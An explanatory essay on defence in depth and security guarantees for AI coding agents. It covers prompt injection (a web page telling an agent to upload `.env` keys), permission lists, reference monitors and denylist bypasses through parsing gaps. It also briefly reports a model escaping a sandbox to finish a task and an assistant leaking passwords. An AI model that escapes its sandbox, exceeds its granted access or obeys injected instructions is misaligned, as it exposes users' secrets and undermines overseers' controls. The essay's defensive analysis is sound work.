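# Defence in Depth and Guarantees in Security Tools for Autonomous AI Agents

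## AI agents, prompt injection and the controls put around them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses a working definition of a system that pursues goals for a user using external tools.

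An agent with tools can delete files, spend money and send private data to strangers, so the companies that sell agents put controls around them, ranging from written instructions to limits enforced by the operating system. Most products combine several controls in the hope that the failure of one will not by itself cause harm. Security engineers call this defence in depth. A security guarantee is stronger. It is a claim that a stated property holds against every attacker in a stated class, under stated assumptions. Whether a control can support such a claim depends on where it acts and what information is available to it at that point.

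### The agent loop

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes on, checks and carries out its tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, general instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working environment, then sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer for the user instead. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

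Each new prompt contains the entire previous one, followed by the latest tool call and its result. The model therefore sees whatever a tool returns at every later step, at least until the harness condenses a long history to save space.

For example, a developer might run such an agent on a laptop, in a project folder that holds a `.env` file with secret keys to the company's database and cloud account. To keep the agent from printing this file, the developer has set a rule that makes the harness refuse commands such as `cat .env`, which it recognises by their text. The developer then asks the agent to read a code library's documentation on the web and move the project to a new version of that library. Someone else wrote that web page, and the developer cannot know who has edited it since.

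This is an ordinary situation. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists tokens in `.env` files among the secrets commonly held on developers' machines, and notes that coding agents run commands with the user's own permissions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested almost the same situation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, giving an agent shell access, a local `.env` file and a web page to summarise. They counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The situation also meets all three conditions of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", which the Frontier Model Forum describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

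### One tool call, from the model to the network

Suppose the agent has read the documentation and the model now requests the shell command `npm install`, which downloads the new version of the library and may run code that comes with it.

The first place to put a control is the prompt. The vendor's general instructions or a file of project notes can include rules such as never revealing secrets and installing only what is needed. Vendors also train models to give some instructions priority over others. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, written for Visual Studio Code users, states that "instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement."

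A classifier is a model that judges whether an input or a proposed action is dangerous. It can check the documentation page before the text reaches the agent's prompt, and according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a small, fast model can do this job. A classifier can also check the command the agent proposes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional reviewer agent in Codex that looks for data theft, probing for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review hits an error or times out, Codex does not run the command.

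The harness then compares the command with its text rules. The rule about `.env` does not match `npm install`. If no other rule allows or blocks the command, the harness may show it to the developer in a dialog and wait for approval or refusal. The value of that answer depends on the developer's attention, which tends to fade after many dialogs.

Nothing happens on the machine until the harness starts the command. The command then becomes a running process that can start further processes, and the harness no longer tracks what each of them does. A sandbox acts at this stage, using the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what the command and every process it starts can reach. By default, Codex lets sandboxed commands write only inside the project folder and temporary directories, but they can still read files in the project, including `.env`.

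Finally, `npm install` has to contact a server. An egress control limits where data may go over the network, for instance by sending all traffic through a proxy that allows only listed destinations. By default, Codex keeps the network off for local commands and asks the user when a command needs it. Microsoft explains that turning on the sandbox in Visual Studio Code does not block outgoing connections unless the user configures that separately.

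The six controls work from different information:

| Control | What makes the decision | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's own model | The whole prompt |
| Classifier | A second model | Incoming content, or the proposed action |
| Text rule | The harness | The text of the command |
| Human approval | The user | The action as the dialog presents it |
| Sandbox | The operating system or virtual machine | The operation a running process attempts |
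| Egress control | A proxy, firewall or the operating system | The connection, usually its destination |

Not every call goes through all six. An agent often has a built-in tool for reading files as well as a shell. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, notes that the sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in reading tool, where the harness's own permission rules control access instead. Bolin similarly says that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The protection around `.env` can therefore depend on which tool the model uses.

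### The three-list gate

Text rules commonly come as three lists. The harness refuses calls that match the deny list, asks the user about calls that match the ask list, and runs calls that match the allow list without asking. OpenAI uses such rules in Codex to let everyday shell commands run, while dangerous ones need approval or are refused. The developer in the example might put the rule about `.env` on the deny list, `npm install` on the ask list and `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, on the allow list.

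The order of the lists matters when a call matches more than one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match even if a rule in a later list is more specific. An allow rule for one harmless `aws` command therefore has no effect if the deny list covers every command that begins with `aws`. OpenAI's *Rules* describes similar controls in Codex for commands that would run outside the sandbox. They are called forbidden, prompt and allow, and the strictest matching rule wins. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. If a user allows all `git` commands but wants to be asked before `git push`, which sends code to a server, Claude Code will ask and Docker's product will not.

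A shell also accepts several commands on one line, so the harness has to split the line before it can apply the lists. Codex splits simple chains and checks each part, so permission for a harmless first command does not carry over to a destructive second one. When the line uses more complicated shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole line without trying to split it.

The lists are part of a longer sequence, which Anthropic sets out for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code. The developer's custom scripts run first, followed by the deny rules and then the ask rules. The permission mode is next, a general setting that can approve a call or hand it to a classifier. The allow rules are then applied, and any call still undecided goes to the developer's approval function, which may ask a person. One stricter mode refuses any call that would otherwise require asking for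 approval.

The harness applies these lists, and the model cannot override the result. A web page may change which command the model requests, but the harness still checks that command against the same lists. The check compares only text, which may not fully show what a command will do.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the name to 2022. It gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it, and the model follows it.

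That is indirect injection, because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early study of such attacks on real applications. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes that a third party carries them out and that the person using the model is often the victim. In the running example, the attacker would place text on the documentation page, perhaps where no human visitor would notice it, asking coding agents to send off the contents of `.env`. Besides web pages, NVIDIA lists code repositories, proposed code changes, project histories, the instruction files that agents read when they start work and the replies of outside tools as possible routes. Underhill's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026) reported that hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps service could lead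 coding agents to use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud, an established company, had been sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop.

Direct injection arrives through the user, who may be an attacker trying to get past the operator's restrictions or may be tricked into running an attacker's prompt. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like a routine request for help. The colleague ran it in Claude Code. Its setup steps included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address.

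Prompt injection is comparable to SQL injection, a weakness in older software. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor can type something that the database will execute. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token, and no part of that process treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing.

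Developers label the parts of a prompt with role tags, which show whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Training teaches the model to give these sources different authority, so it should treat a tool's output as information and never as instructions. But the tags are part of the same stream of text as everything else, and Ye and colleagues found that models partly ignore them and rely more on the style of the text. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The probe gave the model's reasoning text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was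 tagged as the user's words. The detailed case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, and the researchers report similar results in others.

### Three sources of harm

The keys could also leave the laptop without an outside attacker. Anthropic sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Misuse can be malicious, but it also includes running a destructive command without understanding it or telling the agent to skip an annoying check.

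A model can misbehave without anyone intending harm. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords. Anthropic says that its more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

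Outside attackers can use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness and its supporting software. The categories overlap. In the case of the emailed prompt, an outsider's instructions came through an honest employee. Separating them is still useful because a control that works against one threat may fail against another. The rule against `cat .env` may be enough for a model that would have printed the file by accident, but an attacker who knows about the rule can plan around it. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what is being protected.

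### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic describes risk in terms of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of a particular failure, *p*, by the damage it causes, *D*, which gives an expected loss of *p* × *D*. If several separate failures are possible, their expected losses add up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one session in 10,000 leaks the keys and each leak costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 a session. A classifier that stopped nine in ten leaks would cut it to $5. The developer could instead replace the keys in `.env` with ones that open only a test database. If leaking those cost $5,000, the expected loss would fall to 50 cents, even if one session in 10,000 still leaked them.

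The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do if every protection except its hard limits failed. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failure less likely, while the blast radius grows as agents gain abilities and access. For prompt injection, David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which on the laptop include the developer's shell.

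*D* is easier to estimate than *p*. The developer can estimate *D* by listing what the keys give access to. Past sessions give some idea of *p* for accidents, but they are a poor guide for attacks, because *p* then depends on who targets the laptop and how many times they try.

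## What a security guarantee is

A security guarantee does not rest on an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. It has this form:

> For every attacker in class A, under assumptions E, property P holds.

On the developer's laptop, A might be everyone who can write text on a web page the agent reads. P might be that no process the agent starts will open `.env`. E might be that the operating system enforces file permissions correctly and that the agent's processes run under an account without permission to open the file.

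A claim that lacks any of the three cannot be tested. Without P, the claim is that the agent is "secure", and no event on the laptop would count as a breach. Without A, a tester cannot know which attacks count. For example, if a thief could take the laptop and read its disk, the vendor could decide afterwards whether that broke the guarantee. Without E, either the claim is false from the start, because faulty hardware can defeat any software, or the vendor can excuse each failure by adding a new exception.

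A guarantee covers every attack within its stated terms, so a single successful attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can establish it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report by an expert panel for the US Air Force, makes this point about "tiger teams", groups that test a computer system by trying to break into it. The panel knew of no tiger team that had failed, but said that a failure would leave the system's security unknown.

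The panel also wanted designers to write a specification before building a system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) lists four things the specification should contain: how people will use the system, the environment it will run in, the threat, and who may have access to what. The definition of a secure system depends on these four things.

A guarantee can be true and still have little value. For example, a vendor could offer a strong guarantee that holds only if the user carefully reads every approval dialog. That guarantee would not apply to a user who stops reading after the first twenty.

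### Four meanings of the word

People use "guarantee" for at least four kinds of claim. They differ in what follows from a successful attack.

| Claim | What supports it | What one successful attack means |
|---|---|---|
| Proved property | A mathematical argument from stated assumptions | The proof contains an error, or the attack fell outside its terms |
| Security boundary | The vendor's undertaking to defend it | The vendor has a vulnerability to fix |
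| Measured failure rate | Results from a set of test attacks | Perhaps nothing, since the rate allows for some failures |
| Legal warranty | A contract or the law | The customer may have a claim against the vendor |

A security boundary has the same form as a proved property, but the vendor expects to find bugs that violate it and promises to fix them. A legal warranty determines who pays for a failure and does not necessarily make the failure less likely.

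A measured failure rate applies only to the attacks tested, so it can't support a claim about every attacker. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 conference talk for the security company NCC Group, Brauchler calls the guardrails around AI models "statistical measures" and advises developers to treat them only as defence in depth. Such measures can still be worth having, like the classifier in the earlier calculation of expected loss. But that calculation assumes the classifier will keep stopping nine in ten leaks, and an attacker who learns how it works will try to get more past it.

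### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel faced a problem similar to the one on the laptop. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and some of them could write and run their own programs. Existing systems had protections against accidents, but their designers had not expected a user to try to seize control.

The panel recommended building on an idea called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

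- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second volume equates this with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check suspended, so the check was not always in force. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

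Modern operating systems are much larger than GCOS III. They check file permissions each time a process opens a file, and an ordinary process cannot alter the check, so they come close to meeting the first two requirements. They usually fail the third. This is one reason operating system vendors offer to repair flaws in their security boundaries but seldom offer proofs that the boundaries hold.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a language model fits badly in the trusted computing base, the components on which a system's security depends. First, a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Second, nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy. Third, an attacker can use automated search to find inputs that look harmless but lead the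 model to break the policy. The paper describes building provable defences on such a base as "challenging—perhaps impossible".

Even a perfect reference monitor depends on conditions outside itself, all of which belong in E. Anderson assumed that the system correctly identifies its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, communications are safe and the hardware works. The builders also had to be trustworthy, since one of them could leave a backdoor.

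### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce. The monitor checks a program one step at a time and halts it just before a step that would break the policy. Its decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Let σ stand for one run of the program, and let ok(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Schneider showed that any policy such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

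- The policy judges each run separately. A program satisfies it exactly when ok(σ) is true for every possible run σ.
- Nothing that happens later can undo a violation. If ok is false for a finite run, it is false for every continuation of that run.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If ok(σ) is false, then it is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. An example is "No process will open this file", because the monitor can halt any process that tries to open it. "The agent will eventually finish the task" is not a safety property, because an unfinished run could always finish later.

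There are also some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because halting a program does not stop time from passing. It could, however, enforce a limit of ten program steps.

A more serious gap for the laptop concerns information flow, meaning whether a secret influences what an observer can see. Suppose the agent reads the keys and then sends a message. Determining whether the message depends on the keys requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the keys had been different. A single run does not contain that information, so no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a policy that the keys must not influence outgoing messages.

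A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where any attempt to send halts the program. On the laptop, a similar rule could cut off the network once the agent had opened `.env`. This would prevent the leak but also stop a harmless `npm install` from contacting its server. A monitor that allows nothing satisfies every safety property, so any assessment of a guarantee has to include the work it prevents.

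Enforcing the rule also requires the monitor to recognise every way to read the file and every way to send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The program must also be unable to change the monitor. A monitor fails this condition if its rules are in a settings file that the agent can edit.

Several monitors working together enforce all of their policies at once, and adding another cannot undo a safety property that already holds. This applies only to monitors that enforce their policies, so combining two unreliable classifiers does not give the same guarantee.

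Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some policies beyond Schneider's limits. It may also be possible to get past those limits by proving, before a fixed program runs, that it will not break the rules. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to examine, because it chooses its actions as it runs.

### Boundaries and defence in depth in Windows

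Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in October 2024, separates the protections the company undertakes to repair from those it does not. Microsoft asks whether a reported vulnerability violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for supported versions "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it only considers a change in a later version of Windows.

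The document lists ten boundaries and gives the goal of each. One goal is that a user cannot access or tamper with another user's code and data without authorisation, and another is that an unauthorised virtual machine cannot do the same to another virtual machine. Each goal specifies an attacker and a property, and some of the assumptions appear elsewhere in the document. For example, Microsoft does not treat the line between an administrator and the operating system's kernel as a boundary, because an administrator can switch off security features. It also does not count ordinary Windows Server containers as a boundary between hostile customers, because the containers share the kernel. Microsoft recognises only the boundaries it has explicitly named.

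Microsoft also intends to repair flaws in some features that build on the boundaries. One of these, BitLocker, encrypts disks and is meant to stop anyone from obtaining the encrypted data while the device is off. The promise does not cover a running computer.

Microsoft makes no such commitment for defence-in-depth features. By default, it will not issue a security update for a bypass of one, although it may improve the feature later, and it pays rewards for reports about some of these features. It reasons that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because an attacker also needs a flaw in a security boundary or another technique, such as tricking the user. This is less reassuring for an agent that reads web pages, because an attacker may easily be able to use prompt injection as the other technique.

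A feature's stated goal does not always show which group it belongs to. AppLocker is meant to prevent unauthorised applications from running, and Microsoft classes it as defence in depth. Windows Defender Application Control has almost the same purpose, but Microsoft intends to fix bypasses of it, except those that use permitted applications or need administrative rights. A feature that enforces a strict rule is not necessarily a boundary either. Data Execution Prevention stops the processor from running code in certain areas of memory and involves no guesswork, yet Microsoft lists it as defence in depth. It blocks one technique, and an attacker can still use others.

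User Account Control, the dialog that asks for consent before a program makes system-wide changes, is on that list too. In November 2024 Microsoft announced a replacement for users with administrator rights. Holdsworth (2024), in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, called it "a new security boundary with our support to fix any reported security bugs". The main difference from the old dialog is that Windows now runs the approved program through a separate hidden account, so that malware in the user's ordinary account cannot interfere with it.

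Microsoft's *Administrator protection* repeats the commitment, although the company withdrew the feature from an October 2025 update and postponed its release. Because of the new label, Microsoft's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) treats a way to bypass the feature as a vulnerability and rates it "Important". The same notice provides its information "as is" and disclaims all warranties, so a company can promise to repair a flaw while refusing to accept legal liability.

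### Three promises about the laptop

Suppose a vendor promises the developer three things: the exact string `cat .env` will not be run, the file `.env` will not be read, and the agent will not be deceived.

The promise about the string is easy to keep if it is worded precisely: the harness will never start a shell command whose text is exactly `cat .env`. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the model, provided that every shell call goes through the harness and nobody has altered the harness or its rules. The comparison takes a few lines of code, which a programmer can check in full. The promise must specify the harness because a permitted command might start a script containing the same string, which the harness would not detect.

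But the developer wants to protect the keys, not the string. The file can be opened in other ways, so an attacker could copy every key in it while the guarantee still held.

The promise about the file is closer to what the developer wants, and its strength depends on where the vendor enforces it. A check in the harness has to predict from a command's text which files the command will open, while the operating system can check each attempt to open a file, whatever command led to it. Schneider uses file access as an example of a policy that a monitor can enforce in the operating system with little overhead, because programs already have to open files through it.

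Windows offers two file protections that can sound alike. File permissions control which users and groups may access a file, and Microsoft intends to fix failures of them. Controlled Folder Access protects chosen folders from applications that may be malicious, and Microsoft classes it as defence in depth. File permissions are the stronger protection, but they do not help if an agent runs under the developer's own account, as coding agents commonly do, because Windows then treats the agent as an authorised user. To restrict the agent, the developer would have to run it under a separate account or in a sandbox. Any built-in tool that reads files outside the sandbox would need the same restriction.

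Even then, the promise covers only one file, not a second copy of the keys or keys that another program has already loaded into memory. Keeping the promise may also interfere with the work, since the project's tests might need the database key to run.

The promise about deception fails earlier, because there is no agreed definition of P. An agent that reads documentation is supposed to change its behaviour in response. For example, if it reads that the new version of a library needs a different setting, the developer wants it to change the setting. An attacker's instruction on the same page works in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that a user has asked to summarise a reported software problem. The agent finds that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which the user never asked for but would probably be pleased with.

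They suggest that the difference between useful adjustment and harmful injection lies in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Both are hard to establish, because current agents have no reliable record of the source of each instruction and users often leave details of a task open for the agent to fill in. Microsoft has a category called "inference manipulation" for vulnerabilities that let someone manipulate a model's response without changing the model. An engineer can use such a category to judge an incident afterwards, but a guarantee would need a rule that settles every case in advance.

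Web browsers face a similar problem because they constantly download and run code written by strangers. They limit what that code can reach, for instance by preventing one site's code from reading another site's data, but do not promise that the code isn't malicious. A vendor can promise similar limits for an agent, such as that no process it starts will open `.env`, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Some research designs come with proofs of comparable limits.

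## Why matching command text cannot guarantee an outcome

The gap between blocking the string `cat .env` and protecting the keys affects every rule that matches command text. The argument has four steps:

1. A text rule makes its decision from the wording of a command, before the command runs.
2. The harm is an effect on the system, such as keys reaching a stranger or a folder disappearing.
3. Many commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects at different times.
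4. No general method can work out every program's effects from its text.

A text rule can therefore guarantee an outcome only by refusing every command whose effects nobody has established. Few developers would accept that, because they want the agent to run builds, tests and scripts.

### One text, many effects

Many commands can have the same effect; there are several ways to delete a file, for example. A single command can also have different effects. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, so its effect depends on files that the agent may have just edited. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of the command checks in eight coding agents, treats a command's effects as depending on both its text and the state of the machine. That state includes the files inside and outside the project and the settings that the command inherits.

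Let Eff(t, m) stand for the effects of running the text t on a machine in state m, and let H be the set of harmful effects. A rule can safely let t through only if this condition holds:

> For every state m that the attacker can bring about, Eff(t, m) contains nothing in H.

The rule depends only on the command text t, so it cannot allow a command when the machine is in a safe state and refuse it otherwise. To guarantee the outcome, it must always refuse a command that is dangerous in even one state. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes in the project can create such a state for `npm test`. The rule would therefore have to refuse `npm test`, even though running tests is one of the main jobs of a coding agent.

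*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in designing a shell for agents. Controls that judge a tool call in advance work well for sending an email or creating a calendar event, because those tools have clearly defined effects. But the effects of shell commands, according to the paper, "cannot reliably be predicted due to their dynamic nature" and their dependence on context.

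### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. Rice's theorem means that no algorithm can take the text of any program and always determine correctly whether the program has such a property. A property of behaviour depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. Stopping for every input is a property of behaviour, but having the word `cat` in its text is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

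The proof is short enough to adapt to the laptop. Suppose someone had written a perfect checker that could take any program and determine whether running it would open `.env`. Choose any program Q. Then write a new program that first simulates Q entirely in memory, so that Q cannot touch a real file, and afterwards opens `.env`. The new program opens the file if Q eventually stops, and never gets that far if Q runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist. (Rice's theorem is about the results that programs compute, but the same reasoning works for the files they open.)

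A command rule has even less information than this imaginary checker, which receives the whole program. For `npm test`, the rule can check only the text of the command, because the code it runs is in other files.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about many of them. Few people would dispute, for example, that a plain `ls` will list the files in a folder. A checker can also avoid approving harmful programs by approving only those it has shown to be harmless, though it will then refuse some harmless ones too. The extreme case is to refuse everything. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a deny rule that names the entire shell tool removes that tool from the model's view, so the agent has no shell tool with which to do harm.

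Designers can also restrict the language that programs may use until a checker can settle the question. The theorem applies only to prediction, so it does not limit a monitor of Schneider's kind, which halts a running program when it tries to open the file. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

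Rice's theorem therefore means that no text rule can be exact for every program, but it does not show how badly the rules people write perform.

### Fully and incompletely blocked operations

Chen and Lin (2026) measured this limitation for denylists in *One Goal, Many Commands*. They first defined what it means for a list to fall short. A command c has arguments a, the words after the program's name.

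- A **deny-rule** r is a predicate, or yes-or-no test, on a command and its arguments. It blocks the command if r(c, a) is true. A denylist L is a set of deny-rules, and it blocks a command if at least one of its rules does.
- An **operation** o is a change of state. It is a function that takes the state m of some part of the system, such as its files, to a new state o(m). A command performs the operation if running it changes the state from m to o(m).
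- A denylist **fully blocks** an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation and misses none. It **incompletely blocks** the operation if it blocks at least one such command and misses at least one other.

In symbols, L fully blocks o on a given machine when L blocks at least one command that performs o and the following is also true:

> For every command c and arguments a on that machine, if c with a performs o, then some rule r in L has r(c, a) = true.

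(The formula printed in the paper has a negation in the wrong place, but the explanation beneath it has this meaning.)

A deny-rule tests the text of a command, while an operation is a change in the machine, whatever text caused it. The rule against `cat .env` matches one command that performs the operation "print the contents of `.env`", so a list containing that rule blocks the operation at least partly.

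One example is enough to show that a list blocks some command, but showing that it fully blocks an operation, with no command missed, would require an inventory of every program on the machine and every set of arguments each program accepts. The result would hold only for that machine. If the developer later installed a new program, it could provide a way to perform the operation that the unchanged list doesn't block.

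Chen and Lin applied the definitions to 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public GitHub projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They looked at seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. Among the lists that blocked at least one command for a given operation, the share that missed another command for the same operation ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation.

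Repairing the lists would take a lot of work. Lists that blocked file reading needed an average of 217 more commands to block it fully, the most among the seven kinds.

These figures are probably too low. A language model proposed the commands that the lists missed, and although the researchers confirmed each one by running it in a sandbox, there may be others it did not propose. The study also left out network operations and used a single installation of Debian, a version of Linux. However, the figures may be unfair to some authors, because Chen and Lin did not interview anyone and inferred what each author wanted to prevent from what the list already blocked. A list would count as fragile even if its author only wanted to stop the agent from carelessly running one common command.

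The study found statistical support for two causes of incomplete denylists. People who write denylists leave out commands they do not know, since less popular commands were more likely to be missing. They also leave out commands with several uses because they need them for ordinary work. A longer list can fix the first problem, but fixing the second this way would block that work too, so even someone who knew every command would have to choose between an incomplete list and an inconvenient one. These causes have little to do with undecidability, because denylists already fail on well-understood programs, which are much simpler than the cases that Rice's theorem covers.

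### A warning from 2002

System administrators faced this problem long before language models existed. The Unix program `sudo` lets an administrator allow someone to run selected commands with another account's powers, usually those of root, which can do anything on the machine. The administrator can permit all commands with `ALL` and then exclude some with an exclamation mark, which amounts to a denylist.

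The current `sudo` manual, which Arch Linux publishes in a version dated June 2025, warns that it is "generally not effective" to "subtract" commands from `ALL`, and that administrators should consider such restrictions "advisory at best". Debian distributed the same warning, word for word, with version 1.6.6 in 2002. The manual for 1.6.6 also notes that letting a user run "all but a few" commands "rarely works as intended".

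The manual suggests that administrators reinforce such restrictions by policy. An employee who deliberately gets around a limit on a company server knows this is against the rules and may be held accountable. An agent following an attacker's instructions has no such deterrent, and the attacker usually cannot be held accountable either. The advice therefore applies more strongly to agents than to the people the developers wrote it for.

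`sudo` also has an optional mode that moves the check from the typed command to the moment when a permitted program tries to start another one. This catches commands that the user launches from inside an editor, for example. But some programs do not work properly in this mode, and according to the manual, it cannot restrict reading or writing sensitive files from within a shell, so it would not protect `.env`.

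### What better parsing repairs

Some failures of text rules come from crude matching, and vendors can fix those. Like Codex, Claude Code splits a line into separate commands before it applies its rules. According to Anthropic, a deny or ask rule applies if any part of the line matches, even inside a loop or nested within another command. Claude Code runs the line without asking only if it can allow every part.

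Claude Code also strips some wrappers, which are programs that run another command, before matching. For instance, `timeout` stops a command after a set period. Claude Code strips it, so a rule about `npm test` also applies to `timeout 30 npm test`. Users cannot extend the fixed list of wrappers it strips.

A command can also begin by setting variables, which may change how a program behaves, so Claude Code applies an allow rule only if the variables are ones that Anthropic considers safe. Deny and ask rules apply whatever variables the command sets first. When a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the user's file rules, as if the agent had written to it directly. If it cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user rather than treating the command as read-only. It also always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

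One of these checks covers wildcards such as `*`, which the shell replaces with the names of matching files before a program starts. Some of those names can look like options to the program. Claude Code therefore asks before running certain commands that it would normally treat as read-only if they contain a wildcard and the program has options that can write or run something. The replacement depends on which files exist, so the harness cannot determine it from the command text alone.

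Even with these repairs, Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule does not match when the agent invokes the same program in a different form. Anthropic also calls patterns that try to limit a program's arguments, for example to let a download tool contact only one website, "fragile", because the same request can be written in many ways. A rule against reading `.env` applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to file commands that the harness recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. For that case, Anthropic refers users to the sandbox.

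Parsing also creates a problem because the harness parses the line to make its decision and then passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. Li found this arrangement in all eight agents. If the two parsers interpret the line differently, the shell runs something other than what the harness approved. To find such cases, Li gave each command to the vendor's unmodified checker, ran it in an isolated container with the widely used shell Bash, and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a command as a violation if the checker allowed it but its recorded effects broke the policy.

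Seven of the 17 root causes that Li identified were parsing disagreements. One of these, in a parser that two of the products shared, could hide a second command so that even an explicit deny rule did not apply. Vendors can repair each disagreement once someone reports it, but Li counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval, 113 of them for a single open-source agent, OpenClaw.

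A checker that parses every command correctly can still allow harmful ones. Li also tested 55 cases that used only programs the policy approved, all of them tools for inspecting files and text. The policy forbade these programs to change any file or start any unapproved program. In each case the checker and the shell identified the same start and end for every command, and the harm came from features of the approved programs. Of the eight checkers, the strictest allowed 9 cases, and six allowed between 39 and 47. One vendor had written 15 checks for particular programs, but its checker still allowed 20 cases.

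### Allowlists

The approved programs in that experiment were on an allowlist, which is usually safer than a denylist. A command missing from a denylist can run, whereas one missing from an allowlist makes the harness prompt the user or refuse, and someone will probably notice the interruption and correct the list. An allowlist is also easier to examine because its safety depends on a limited number of entries that a person can study individually, while the safety of a denylist depends on every program that is not on it.

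However, the safer default protects users only as well as they answer the permission prompt. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. If a user approves almost everything, an unlisted command is almost as likely to run as an allowed one.

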